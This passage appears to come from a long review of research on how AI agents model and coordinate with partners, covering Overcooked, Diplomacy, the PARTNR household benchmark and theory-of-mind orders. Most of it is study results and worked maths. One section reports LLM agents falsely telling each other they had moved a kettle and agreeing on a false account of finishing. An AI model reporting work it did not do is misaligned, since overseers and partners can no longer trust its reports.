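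But a pool of training partners can vary in skill and conventions without varying in preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play adds onions to the pot anyway, producing a mixed soup that nobody ordered. All of its training partners had wanted the highest score and didn't mind how they got it. More skill levels and conventions wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed practice with partners who had other preferences.

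These experiments are now dated because they used small networks trained on a single game, while an LLM agent can enter a kitchen it has never practised in. Researchers still use Overcooked. *CooT* (2025), for example, has people play with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. But with LLM agents, much of the work on partner models has moved from training to what an agent can infer about its partner during the game.

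### Revising a belief about a partner

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Overcooked in which two cooks make burritos. An LLM chooses the agent's task, such as boiling rice or washing a plate, and a simpler program carries it out step by step. If the partner changes plan halfway through, the agent may carry on with a task that is no longer useful.

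Their system, BayesBeliefAgent, keeps a probability for each skill that the partner might be using. It can't see the skill, only the partner's movements, so it asks how likely those movements would be under each one. In slightly simplified notation, the update is

$$b_t(\psi) = \eta \, b_{t'}(\psi) \prod_{l=t'+1}^{t} \pi(a_l \mid \psi)$$

where ψ is a skill, *b*ₜ′(ψ) is its probability before the latest movements, *a*ₗ is the partner's action at step *l*, and π(*a*ₗ | ψ) is the chance of that action if the partner is using that skill. The factor η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The starting probabilities come from counting how often the partner has used each skill so far and adding one to each count.

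Suppose there are only two skills, and the partner has boiled rice three times and washed plates once. The starting probabilities are 4/6 for rice and 2/6 for plates. The partner then takes two steps that each have a 90% chance if it is going to boil rice and a 30% chance if it is going to wash plates. The odds in favour of rice rise from 2 to 1 to 18 to 1, or about 95%. The next step is towards the sink, which has a 2% chance if the partner is going to boil rice and a 60% chance if it is going to wash plates. The probability of rice drops to 37.5%, and the probability of plates rises to 62.5%.

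Before making that last update, the agent checks whether the new evidence contradicts its old belief. Under the rice hypothesis, the three steps had a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.016. This is below the threshold of 0.04, so the agent may drop its current task and ask the LLM for a new one. It does so only if the hypothesis it previously thought most likely had a probability of at least 65% and had been the favourite for three updates, the agent is partway through a task, and a six-step waiting period since its last interruption is over. These conditions stop it from changing plan every time its partner takes an odd step.

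The method has two weak points. First, the agent doesn't know how its partner carries out a skill, so it estimates π from how it would carry out the skill itself. A partner who takes an unusual route to the rice could seem to be heading for the sink. Second, the test multiplies the probabilities of up to ten actions. As Goel and colleagues describe the test, ten ordinary steps with a 70% chance each would count as a contradiction, since 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.03.

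### Equal accuracy, different results

Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent with 12 artificial partners it had not played with before. They made each partner by adding rewards or penalties for certain jobs, so that one might favor washing plates and another avoid it. There were four partners each for logistics (plating and washing), cooking (chopping and boiling) and sourcing (fetching mushrooms and rice). Testing these three groups in three kitchens gives nine settings. The table shows the average team reward over five runs with each partner, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the LLM. ProAgent is an earlier LLM agent that predicts its partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt a task in response. TALENTS is a non-LLM agent trained on the game with many simulated partners.

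| Partners | Kitchen | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Open | 1,533 | 732 | 1,212 |
| Logistics | Ring | 663 | 313 | 1,019 |
| Logistics | Forced Coordination | 14 | 0 | 53 |
| Cooking | Open | 337 | 388 | 398 |
| Cooking | Ring | 231 | 161 | 935 |
| Cooking | Forced Coordination | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| Sourcing | Open | 1,420 | 549 | 1,101 |
| Sourcing | Ring | 506 | 271 | 1,237 |
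| Sourcing | Forced Coordination | 18 | 9 | 38 |

BayesBeliefAgent beat ProAgent in eight of the nine settings, sometimes by a factor of two. TALENTS beat BayesBeliefAgent in seven, so practice with varied partners still mattered a lot in 2026.

The most useful result is that BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent were almost equally good at identifying what their partners were doing. They differed in what they did next. Goel and colleagues counted the decisions where an agent was right about its partner's skill but still chose or continued a task that didn't complement it. They call the share of such decisions the belief-action gap:

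| Kitchen | Measure | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Correct about partner's skill | 79% | 78% |
| Open | Belief-action gap | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | Correct about partner's skill | 71% | 71% |
| Ring | Belief-action gap | 28% | 38% |
| Forced Coordination | Correct about partner's skill | 61% | 60% |
| Forced Coordination | Belief-action gap | 42% | 47% |

This is the difference between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues described, measured in a task with a shared goal. More accurate predictions can't explain the higher rewards, because the predictions were no more accurate. (The paper is inconsistent about the comparison. Its appendix reports exactly the same differences in the gap as a comparison with BayesBeliefAgent with its interruptions switched off. If that is what the figures show, they are a cleaner test of interruption, because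 everything else about the agent stayed the same.)

The size of the benefit is less certain. In the Open kitchen with logistics partners, BayesBeliefAgent led ProAgent by 801 points. Its reward fell from 1,533 to 1,190 without interruptions, and to 1,080 without any belief about the partner. That was still 348 points above ProAgent, so over 40% of the lead did not depend on modelling the partner and may have come from different instructions to the LLM. Goel and colleagues also calculated how certain the effect of interruptions was, combining the three Forced Coordination settings into one. Interruptions clearly narrowed the belief-action gap in five of seven comparisons but clearly raised the reward in only two.

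The gap depends on which tasks count as complementary. Goel and colleagues defined these in advance, using a table that ignores the layout of the kitchen and the state of the orders. Under this definition, doing the same kind of work as the partner is never complementary, even when having two cooks prepare meat would finish an order fastest.

Interrupting selectively mainly saved computation. With logistics partners in the Open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself about twice per game. Simpler rules, such as replanning every ten steps, caused 43 to 169 replans and earned almost the same reward. With cooking partners, replanning every ten steps scored 515, compared with 337 for BayesBeliefAgent.

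A newer LLM didn't reliably help either. When Goel and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, the reward rose in three of the six Open and Ring settings and fell in the other three. Results also varied widely with the partner. In a separate test in the Open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 720 with a copy of itself and 1,917 with TALENTS. All of these partners were programs, and Goel and colleagues leave human partners who change their strategy during a game to future work. A person might also notice the agent's interruptions and change plans in response, and the belief update doesn't account for this.

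### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Overcooked, the cooks at least want the same thing. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes down orders for their units and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support only works if it matches that player's order exactly, so allies have to predict each other. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages. If the game ends without a winner, each player's score is

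$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where *C*ᵢ is the number of centres that player *i* controls. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 1/7 each, or 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. It didn't need to learn from human games because, when one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy in a balanced game won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. DORA can therefore do well without a model of its opponent, though one might help it win by more.

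With seven players, that guarantee no longer holds. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent in games with six copies of another. Two of the other agents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019, *No Press Diplomacy*) trained DipNet to imitate people, using more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot starts from human play and looks one move ahead.

| Single agent | Six others | Single agent's score |
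|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. DORA beat the average among DipNets, though by much less than SearchBot did. The last two rows compare two versions of DORA that had the same design and differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

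Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run had probably settled on a different equilibrium. For example, two allies can take a province if A attacks and B supports, or the other way round, but an ally that has learned one arrangement is useless to a player that has learned the other. This is the doorway problem repeated over many turns and a whole map. Each DORA modelled its own group very accurately, but that accuracy was of little use with players from outside the group.

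### Staying close to human play

The six partners in those tests were programs. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, later tested agents with people, including a new one called Diplodocus. When Diplodocus plans, it weighs the value of a move against how far the move departs from human play. Each player *i* in its planning has the objective

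$$\tilde u_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here π*ᵢ* is the player's policy, meaning the probability that it gives to each action, and π₋*ᵢ* stands for everyone else's policies. The term *u*ᵢ is the reward that the player can expect from them. The policy τ*ᵢ* is an imitation of how people play, and λ*ᵢ* sets how much it costs to depart from it. The size of the departure is the KL divergence,

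$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows quickly when π favours actions that people rarely choose.

Suppose a player has two options. People support an ally's attack 90% of the time in this position, and the program values that at 0.20. They attack somewhere else 10% of the time, and the program values that at 0.25. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a weight of

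$$\tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1, support has a weight of 0.9 × *e*² = 6.65 and the other attack has 0.1 × *e*²·⁵ = 1.22. The player therefore chooses the other attack 1.22/7.87 = 15.5% of the time, slightly more often than people do. Always choosing it would have a KL divergence of log 10 = 2.3, and so a penalty of 0.23, which is far more than the 0.05 it could gain. Changing λ changes the choice dramatically:

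| λ | Chance of the other attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% |

The larger λ is, the more closely a player imitates people instead of going for the highest value. After the first turn, Diplodocus models each player's λ as anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, which gives a mixture of conventional and ambitious players. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so it doesn't copy people's mistakes even though it predicts that the others will play roughly like people.

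Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. BRBot, another program in the tournament, had trained to get the best results against a model that only imitated people.

| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
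| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Human data clearly helped here, as the difference between DORA and the other three agents is too large to be luck. In this game, agents that played more like people also did better with them. During training, DORA's play became less like people's, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well.

The comparison with BRBot suggests that the kind of fidelity matters too. A model that imitates people tends to play worse than they do, so an agent that trains against it can learn to rely on blunders that real players don't make. Diplodocus assumes that people will usually avoid very bad moves. Its lead over BRBot in the tournament was within the margin of error, but it also led 28–29% to 18% in games against a mix of other programs.

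A high score in Diplomacy doesn't necessarily show that a program is a good partner. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so every point Diplodocus gained came from the other players, including its allies. The best evidence on partnership comes from three expert players who reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

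## Household tasks: sharing knowledge and predicting the partner

In a house, an agent sees only the room it is in, whereas the cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen and Diplomacy players can see the whole board. While the agent searches the bedroom for a cup, its partner may be washing that cup in the kitchen. Under this condition, called partial observability, each agent has to keep track of a world that its partner is changing out of sight. Two studies from 2026 use the same simulated home to test whether it helps to see the partner, share knowledge, predict the partner's next action, or talk.

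### A robot and a person in a simulated house

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) contains 100,000 household tasks set in 60 simulated houses. In each task, a robot and a simulated person receive an instruction in ordinary English, such as to move all the dirty plates to the sink. Some tasks have steps that must happen in a certain order, and some include actions the robot can't do, such as washing. The pair succeeds only if it meets every condition in the instruction.

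An LLM chooses each agent's actions, such as "go to the table" or "pick up the cup", and a simpler program carries them out. Before each choice, the LLM reads a text summary of the agent's world graph, which records the furniture in each room and the objects on or in each piece of furniture, such as a clean cup on the kitchen table. The agent knows the rooms and furniture from the start but has to find the objects. If its partner moves the cup after the agent has found it, the graph keeps the old position until the agent gets new information.

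This graph, which researchers often call a world model, records the present state. The LLM still has to predict what will happen next. Errors in the graph led teams to complete fewer tasks. Teams completed 57% of tasks when the simulator supplied exact information about what they had seen, but only 30% when software built the graph from camera images. The software sometimes mistook shelves for tables or put a table in the wrong room, and the LLMs struggled to correct these errors.

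An accurate record didn't make two agents a good team, though. The LLM agents in this table used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with exact information about everything they had found:

| Team | Average steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM agent | 2,519 | 73% |
| Two agents, one LLM planning for both | 2,298 | 74% |
| Two agents, each with its own LLM | 3,295 | 73% |
| One person | 3,047 | 93% |
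| Two people | 2,370 | 93% |
| One person and an LLM robot | 4,268 | 91% |

Adding a second person reduced the number of steps by 22%, while adding a second LLM agent increased it by 31%. The LLM agents repeated each other's work and moved things that didn't need moving. When one LLM planned for both agents, the pair was faster than a single agent, so the problem came from planning separately. Working with the LLM robot also made people 40% slower than working alone. The human-robot pairs still completed 91% of tasks because people adapted to the robot's mistakes. A smaller, faster LLM trained on these tasks reduced the average to 3,443 steps, which was still more than one person needed alone.

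### Why two planners have a harder problem than one

The general form of this problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that each agent must choose its actions using only local information, even though its choices affect the other agents.

A complete plan gives an agent an action for every sequence of observations it might have had. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, each between two actions, and sees either a cup or no cup after each action. It needs an instruction for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. With five decisions, there are 31 situations and about two billion plans. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans.

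A lone agent can search the possible futures one branch at a time instead of comparing all of its plans, so it needs relatively little memory. If it finds no cup in the kitchen, for example, it can work out what to do next without considering what it would have done if it had found one.

Two separate agents can't break the problem up so easily. If A finds no cup, its best action depends on what B will do next, which depends on what B has seen. A doesn't know what B has seen, so its plan has to work for every possibility. B's plan likewise has to work for everything A might have seen. Changing one instruction in A's plan can change which instructions are best throughout B's.

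*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents over a limited number of steps, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and in practice an exact solution may take double exponential time. For one agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That is still difficult, but researchers believe it is much easier than the problem with two or more agents.

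This gap closes when agents can send each other everything they observe at no cost. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that no other communication policy can then do better than sending everything. The team can act like a single agent, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. If messages may have a cost, the general problem remains NEXP-complete.

Some restrictions also make the problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it is NP-complete if neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other observes, and the two agents together see the whole state. A shared house doesn't meet these conditions because one agent can move the cup that the other is looking for.

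These results describe how hard it is to find the best possible plan in the worst case. Many chores are much easier than the worst case, and LLM agents don't search for perfect plans anyway. But the proofs assume that the planner already knows the exact probability of every outcome and observation, so two agents with a perfect world model can still face a very hard coordination problem.

### Sharing what each agent has seen

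Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, changed PARTNR so that each agent's graph contained only what that agent had seen. (In the original version, the robot also had access to what the simulated person saw.) They then switched three features on and off separately:

- **Seeing the partner.** When both agents are in the same room, each gets a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple". It also learns which objects its partner can see at that moment.
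- **Sharing object knowledge.** When they are in the same room, both graphs update to show the latest position and state of every object that either agent knows about. The agents share no plans, and nothing in the graph shows which agent the information came from.
- **Predicting the partner.** Before choosing its own action, each agent has to write down what it thinks its partner will do next.

Szlatincsán and colleagues tested all eight on/off combinations of the three features with four LLMs: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and DeepSeek V3.2. Both agents in a team used the same LLM, and each of the 32 teams attempted the same 1,000 tasks once.

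The next table shows the results without prediction. Each cell gives the average number of steps, followed by wasted effort (the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily).

| LLM | Neither | Objects shared | Partner visible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,214; 62% | 4,914; 70% | 4,022; 59% | 3,781; 59% |
| Llama 70B | 3,056; 39% | 3,041; 43% | 3,425; 37% | 3,095; 37% |
| Gemini | 4,118; 44% | 3,081; 38% | 3,193; 33% | 2,911; 33% |
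| DeepSeek | 3,857; 38% | 2,951; 35% | 3,112; 28% | 2,794; 28% |

Sharing object knowledge cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, whose agents spent less time searching, but made almost no difference for Llama 70B. The success rates of all three changed by less than one percentage point.

Sharing lowered Llama 8B's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%, a drop of about three standard errors, which is too large to dismiss as noise. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't infer why its graph had changed. For example, an agent's graph might show a plate on the table and then, after the agents meet in the hallway, show it in the sink. The updated graph gives the plate's correct position but doesn't show whether the partner has finished with it or is coming back to wash it.

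This explanation fits the other results for Llama 8B. When its agents could also see each other, the success rate recovered to 62.3%. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and the longer list of objects alone might have lowered a small model's success rate. A simple test would be to label each shared fact with the agent it came from.

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four LLMs, with the largest drops for Gemini and DeepSeek. Their success rates rose by only about one point, which is within the uncertainty of a single run. Llama 70B wasted less effort but took 12% more steps.

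Much of the time saved came at the end of the task. The robot usually finished before the simulated person, probably because jobs such as washing have to wait until someone has brought the object over. With Gemini, the simulated person made 36% of its decisions after the robot had stopped, compared with 21% when the agents shared object knowledge and could see each other. So a robot can complete more than half of the jobs and still leave its partner to finish alone.

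### Knowing where everything is

Szlatincsán and colleagues also gave the two Llama models a complete, constantly updated record of the house. This is the study's best test of the effect of an accurate picture of the physical world, because neither agent can have outdated information about an object.

In the comparison without partner visibility or prediction, both models took 43% fewer steps. The success rate rose from 60.9% to 64.7% for Llama 8B and from 76.0% to 76.9% for Llama 70B. Llama 70B had done slightly better, at 77.5%, when its agents had incomplete records but could share object knowledge and see each other.

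Most of the wasted effort also remained. At its best, Llama 70B wasted 36.5% of its effort without complete information and 31.5% with it. For Llama 8B, the figures were 58.5% and 54.8%. Two agents could both know exactly where a cup was and both decide to fetch it because, as with the robots at the doorway, better information about the world doesn't determine which of them should go.

Letting these agents see each other reduced wasted effort further, from 35.6% to 31.5% for Llama 70B and from 60.0% to 54.8% for Llama 8B. Information about the partner helped them avoid duplicating work even when they knew everything about the house. It didn't help them complete more tasks, and the success rate fell by about two points for Llama 8B.

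### Requiring a prediction

If agents waste effort because they don't know what their partner will do next, asking them to predict it seems sensible. The result was worse in 15 of 16 comparisons. Each cell shows the success rate without prediction, followed by the rate with it:

| LLM | Neither | Objects shared | Partner visible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 60.9% → 55.0% | 54.3% → 56.2% | 58.8% → 56.6% | 62.3% → 57.2% |
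| Llama 70B | 76.0% → 72.9% | 76.9% → 72.1% | 76.2% → 72.5% | 77.5% → 72.8% |
| Gemini | 80.4% → 76.0% | 79.9% → 75.8% | 81.2% → 79.1% | 81.1% → 78.6% |
| DeepSeek | 82.3% → 75.2% | 82.2% → 75.6% | 83.6% → 78.4% | 82.4% → 80.0% |

The exception is Llama 8B with shared object knowledge, which gained 1.9 points, a difference small enough to be noise. Sharing alone had done the most harm in this setting.

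Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the losses to premature commitment, in which an agent acts on what it expects its partner to do instead of waiting to see what happens. Suppose one plate is left on the table. The robot predicts that the person will take it, and the person predicts that the robot will. Both stop, which avoids duplicated work but leaves the plate on the table.

Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when agents had to predict their partner, as expected if they were leaving more work to each other. This evidence is only indirect, because the study doesn't count how many tasks failed because agents left work to each other.

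Each team ran only once, so a drop of two or three points in one comparison could easily be chance. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. If prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least 15 of 16 would point in the same direction about once in 2,000 times. The comparisons use the same tasks and the same four LLMs, so they aren't fully independent and the true odds are less extreme. A single run also doesn't show whether a team would succeed again on the same task.

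### Were the predictions simply too poor?

The agents may have failed because their predictions were bad, in which case better ones would help. Judging this depends on how predictions are scored. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup to a table when its partner predicts what the robot will do next. Under lenient scoring, "go to the table" is correct even though the robot is already doing that, while under strict scoring only "put the cup on the table" is correct.

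Strict scoring lowered accuracy by more than a third on average. The remaining scores count a prediction as correct if it names the right type of action, even if it names the wrong object. On this measure, the best score was 35.4% when agents had only their own or shared records. With complete information about the house, Llama 70B reached 43.8% for the robot and 45.9% for the simulated person.

DeepSeek's results support the idea that accuracy was the problem. The table compares the robot's accuracy at predicting types of action, scored leniently, with the percentage points of success that its team lost by predicting:

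| Information | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek loss | Llama 70B accuracy | Llama 70B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.9% | 7.1 | 38.5% | 3.1 |
| Objects shared | 37.1% | 6.6 | 43.6% | 4.8 |
| Partner visible | 43.8% | 5.2 | 52.9% | 3.7 |
| Both | 49.0% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 4.7 |

DeepSeek's drop in success shrank as its predictions improved. Llama 70B's predictions also improved, but its drop in success did not shrink. Gemini predicted about equally well with shared objects (49.4%) and with a visible partner (48.7%), but its success dropped twice as much with shared objects.

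The tests with complete information give the poor-prediction explanation more support. Llama 70B predicted better than before and lost only 1.6 points without partner visibility and 0.6 points with it. Llama 8B still predicted poorly and lost 6.2 and 2.3 points, almost the same as before. But differences this small are uncertain with one run each, and complete information may also have helped Llama 70B in ways unrelated to prediction.

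Besides changing what the agents knew about each other, the instruction to predict made the prompt longer, added a list of the partner's possible actions and included a different example. The agents also had to reason about two actions within the same limit of 250 tokens (short pieces of text) per decision. Any of these changes could make an LLM choose worse actions, even if its prediction was right.

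To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give agents predictions of known quality. One group could receive the partner's true next action, another could receive a deliberately wrong action, and a third could receive a prompt of the same length with no prediction. Szlatincsán and colleagues did not vary prediction quality this way.

The closest evidence is the original PARTNR test in which one LLM planned for both agents and so knew both plans. The single LLM needed 30% fewer steps than two separate LLMs and succeeded about as often (74% versus 73%). This suggests that accurate knowledge of a partner's plan can save a lot of time. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of prediction, because a single planner also decides who does what.

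Inaccurate predictions probably explain part of the harm, especially for DeepSeek, but the data don't show that accurate ones would have raised success above the level without prediction. Accuracy may not be enough, either. In Overcooked, Goel and colleagues found that agents often chose unsuitable tasks even when they were right about their partner. How accurate a prediction must be to be worth acting on also depends on how much harm a wrong one would do.

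### Talking instead of predicting

Agents could avoid guessing by telling each other what they have seen and what they plan to do. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) tested this with a robot and a humanoid in PARTNR. The agents started in different rooms with separate world graphs and could message each other in ordinary English.

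To measure whether talking brought the agents' pictures of the house closer together, they compared the sets of things each agent knew about. If these sets are *V*₁ and *V*₂, their overlap is

$$\frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

or the number of things in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the robot has seen a cup, a plate and a lamp, while the humanoid has seen the lamp and a book. They share one item out of four, so the overlap is 0.25. If the robot mentions the cup and the plate, the humanoid now knows about all four items and the robot about three. The overlap rises to 3/4, a gain of 0.5 from talking.

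Suppose the robot instead mentions a vase and a toy box that neither agent has seen. The measure adds both to the humanoid's set but not to the robot's. The two sets now share one item out of six, so the overlap falls to 0.17.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also measured conflict, which they define as both agents choosing the same action on the same target when they decide at the same moment. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic:

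| Communication | Tasks completed | Conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| A message takes a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| A message takes a turn, frequent messages encouraged | 47.1% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Messages are free, frequent messages encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Messages almost eliminated conflict, but the team completed far fewer tasks. Conflict and success also fell with two other older models, by 60 and 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 41 and 5 points for Mistral Large.

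Agents can't act on a turn they use to talk, but these lost turns are unlikely to explain most of the harm. When messages no longer used up a turn, the success rate fell further. That version also changed the format of the agents' responses, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of losing a turn.

The conflict measure may also exaggerate the benefit of talking. It counts only moments when both agents decide at the same time, and it leaves out cases where they choose different actions that interfere with each other. The silent agents chose identical actions at 94% of those moments and still completed 71% of tasks, so these conflicts can't have been very damaging.

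The reported sample size is also inconsistent with the results. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report that the table covers 80 tasks, but a 70.6% success rate would then mean 56.5 completed tasks, and their definition of success doesn't allow for half a task. All five success rates fit a sample of 51. If that is the real number, the gap between silence and messages that take a turn is only nine tasks.

Talking didn't bring the agents' world graphs closer together overall. Silent agents explored much of the same space and ended with an overlap of 0.92. When sending a message used up a turn, the overlap in what the agents had seen was 0.67, and including what they had told each other lowered it to 0.51. According to the record, about two-thirds of the things they mentioned by name were things neither agent had seen. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left those out, talking raised the overlap by 0.19.

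They mostly treat these references as LLM hallucinations, but some of the objects were probably real. In one task, an agent reported that it had put a toy pineapple next to some toy food on a counter. The record listed one of those three items as unseen by both agents, yet the team went on to complete the task. The record may have been out of date, so the true share of invented objects is probably lower than two-thirds.

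Some of the false messages were clearly harmful. In another task, a team had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then to the dining room. At the first step, the robot said it had already moved the kettle. The humanoid replied that it couldn't find the kettle, but one step later it confirmed that the job was done. When the robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid wrongly corrected it. They skipped the lamp and the backpack, and by the end they agreed, falsely, that they had put the kettle on a chair. They met none of the task's conditions, while the silent team met 83% of them.

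This is consistent with the proof that free communication makes planning easier, because the proof assumes that agents send what they have observed and make the best use of what they receive. The object sharing in Szlatincsán and colleagues' study comes much closer to meeting those assumptions. It was instant and free and transmitted only correct information. With it, the three stronger LLMs kept their success rates, and two of them finished much sooner. The studies used different LLMs and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that exchanging observations automatically is safer than letting agents like these describe the house in their own words.

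## How deeply agents reason about each other

A household robot may leave the last plate for its partner without considering that the partner may be leaving it for the robot. One remedy is for the robot to also reason about what its partner expects it to do. Researchers call the number of layers in this kind of reasoning the order of theory of mind. Asking "what will she do?" is first-order, and asking "what does she think I will do?" is second-order.

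Reasoning more deeply about a partner may not give an agent a better model of that partner, because each layer adds an assumption about how the partner thinks, and that assumption can be wrong.

### Three rounds by hand

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, use a game that amounts to the doorway problem played again and again. Two agents choose A or B at the same moment, without messages. Each gets 5 points if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Their orders lead to different rules:

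- A zero-order agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. In effect, it expects the partner to repeat its last choice, so it picks the other option.
- A first-order agent assumes that its partner is zero-order and will switch away from the agent's own last choice. It therefore stays where it is.
- A second-order agent assumes that its partner is first-order and will stay put. It therefore picks the option that the partner didn't choose last time.

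Suppose both agents have just chosen A:

| Round | Two zero-order agents | Two first-order agents | Zero-order with first-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, B | A, A | B, A |
| 2 | A, A | A, A | B, A |
| 3 | B, B | A, A | B, A |

The two agents in the zero-order pair switch at the same time forever, like people who keep dodging the same way in a corridor. The first-order pair never moves because each agent is waiting for the other to switch. The mixed pair succeeds immediately and keeps succeeding.

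A second-order agent makes the same choices as a zero-order one here, so it fails to coordinate with a zero-order partner or another second-order one. Each further layer of reasoning flips the choice, so even-order agents switch and odd-order agents stay. A seventh-order agent would therefore do no better than a first-order one.

In all the failing pairs, the agents' predictions are wrong. The first-order agents keep expecting a switch that never happens. So a more elaborate partner model isn't necessarily more accurate, and the argument for better models fails at its first step.

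### Matched and mismatched orders

Mu and colleagues gave agents fixed orders and tested them on four tasks, using Llama 3.3 70B throughout. The repeated game lasted 15 rounds, for a maximum of 75 points. In two grid tasks, each agent had to reach its own target without entering the other's square or swapping places with it. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to back away from its target to let the other pass. The fourth task was to cook and deliver soup in Overcooked. Each pair had 30 runs:

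| Orders | Points in repeated game | Steps, grid 1 (limit 30) | Steps, grid 2 (limit 30) | Steps, Overcooked (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

Pairs whose orders differed by one did well on everything, while the others mostly ran out of time.

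The gap is so wide partly because of how Mu and colleagues set up the tests. They started every repeated game from a failed round, since a random start would succeed about half the time and agents that coordinate once tend to keep doing so. They also rearranged the kitchen to make it perfectly symmetrical and set the LLM to choose with very little randomness. Two agents flipping coins would average 37.5 points in the repeated game, far more than any mismatched pair in the table.

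Matching mattered less in a further test, which added a third option and made the LLM's choices more random. With the third option, whatever one partner chose, two of the other's choices would coordinate with it. Mismatched pairs scored between 40.5 and 66 points, and matched pairs between 46.5 and 74. Choosing at random would earn 50, so one matched pair did worse than chance. Because the test made both changes at once, it can't show which mattered more.

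### Estimating a partner's order

An agent meeting a stranger doesn't know the stranger's order. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that works it out by simulating a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order partner and checking which one predicts the real partner best. One version uses an algorithm called Hedge. Each order *k* starts with a weight of 1, and after every round the agent updates it:

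$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \, e^{-\eta \ell_k}$$

Here ℓₖ is 1 if order *k*'s prediction of the partner was wrong and 0 if it was right. The learning rate η is 1. The agent then picks an order with probability proportional to its weight and responds to that order's prediction.

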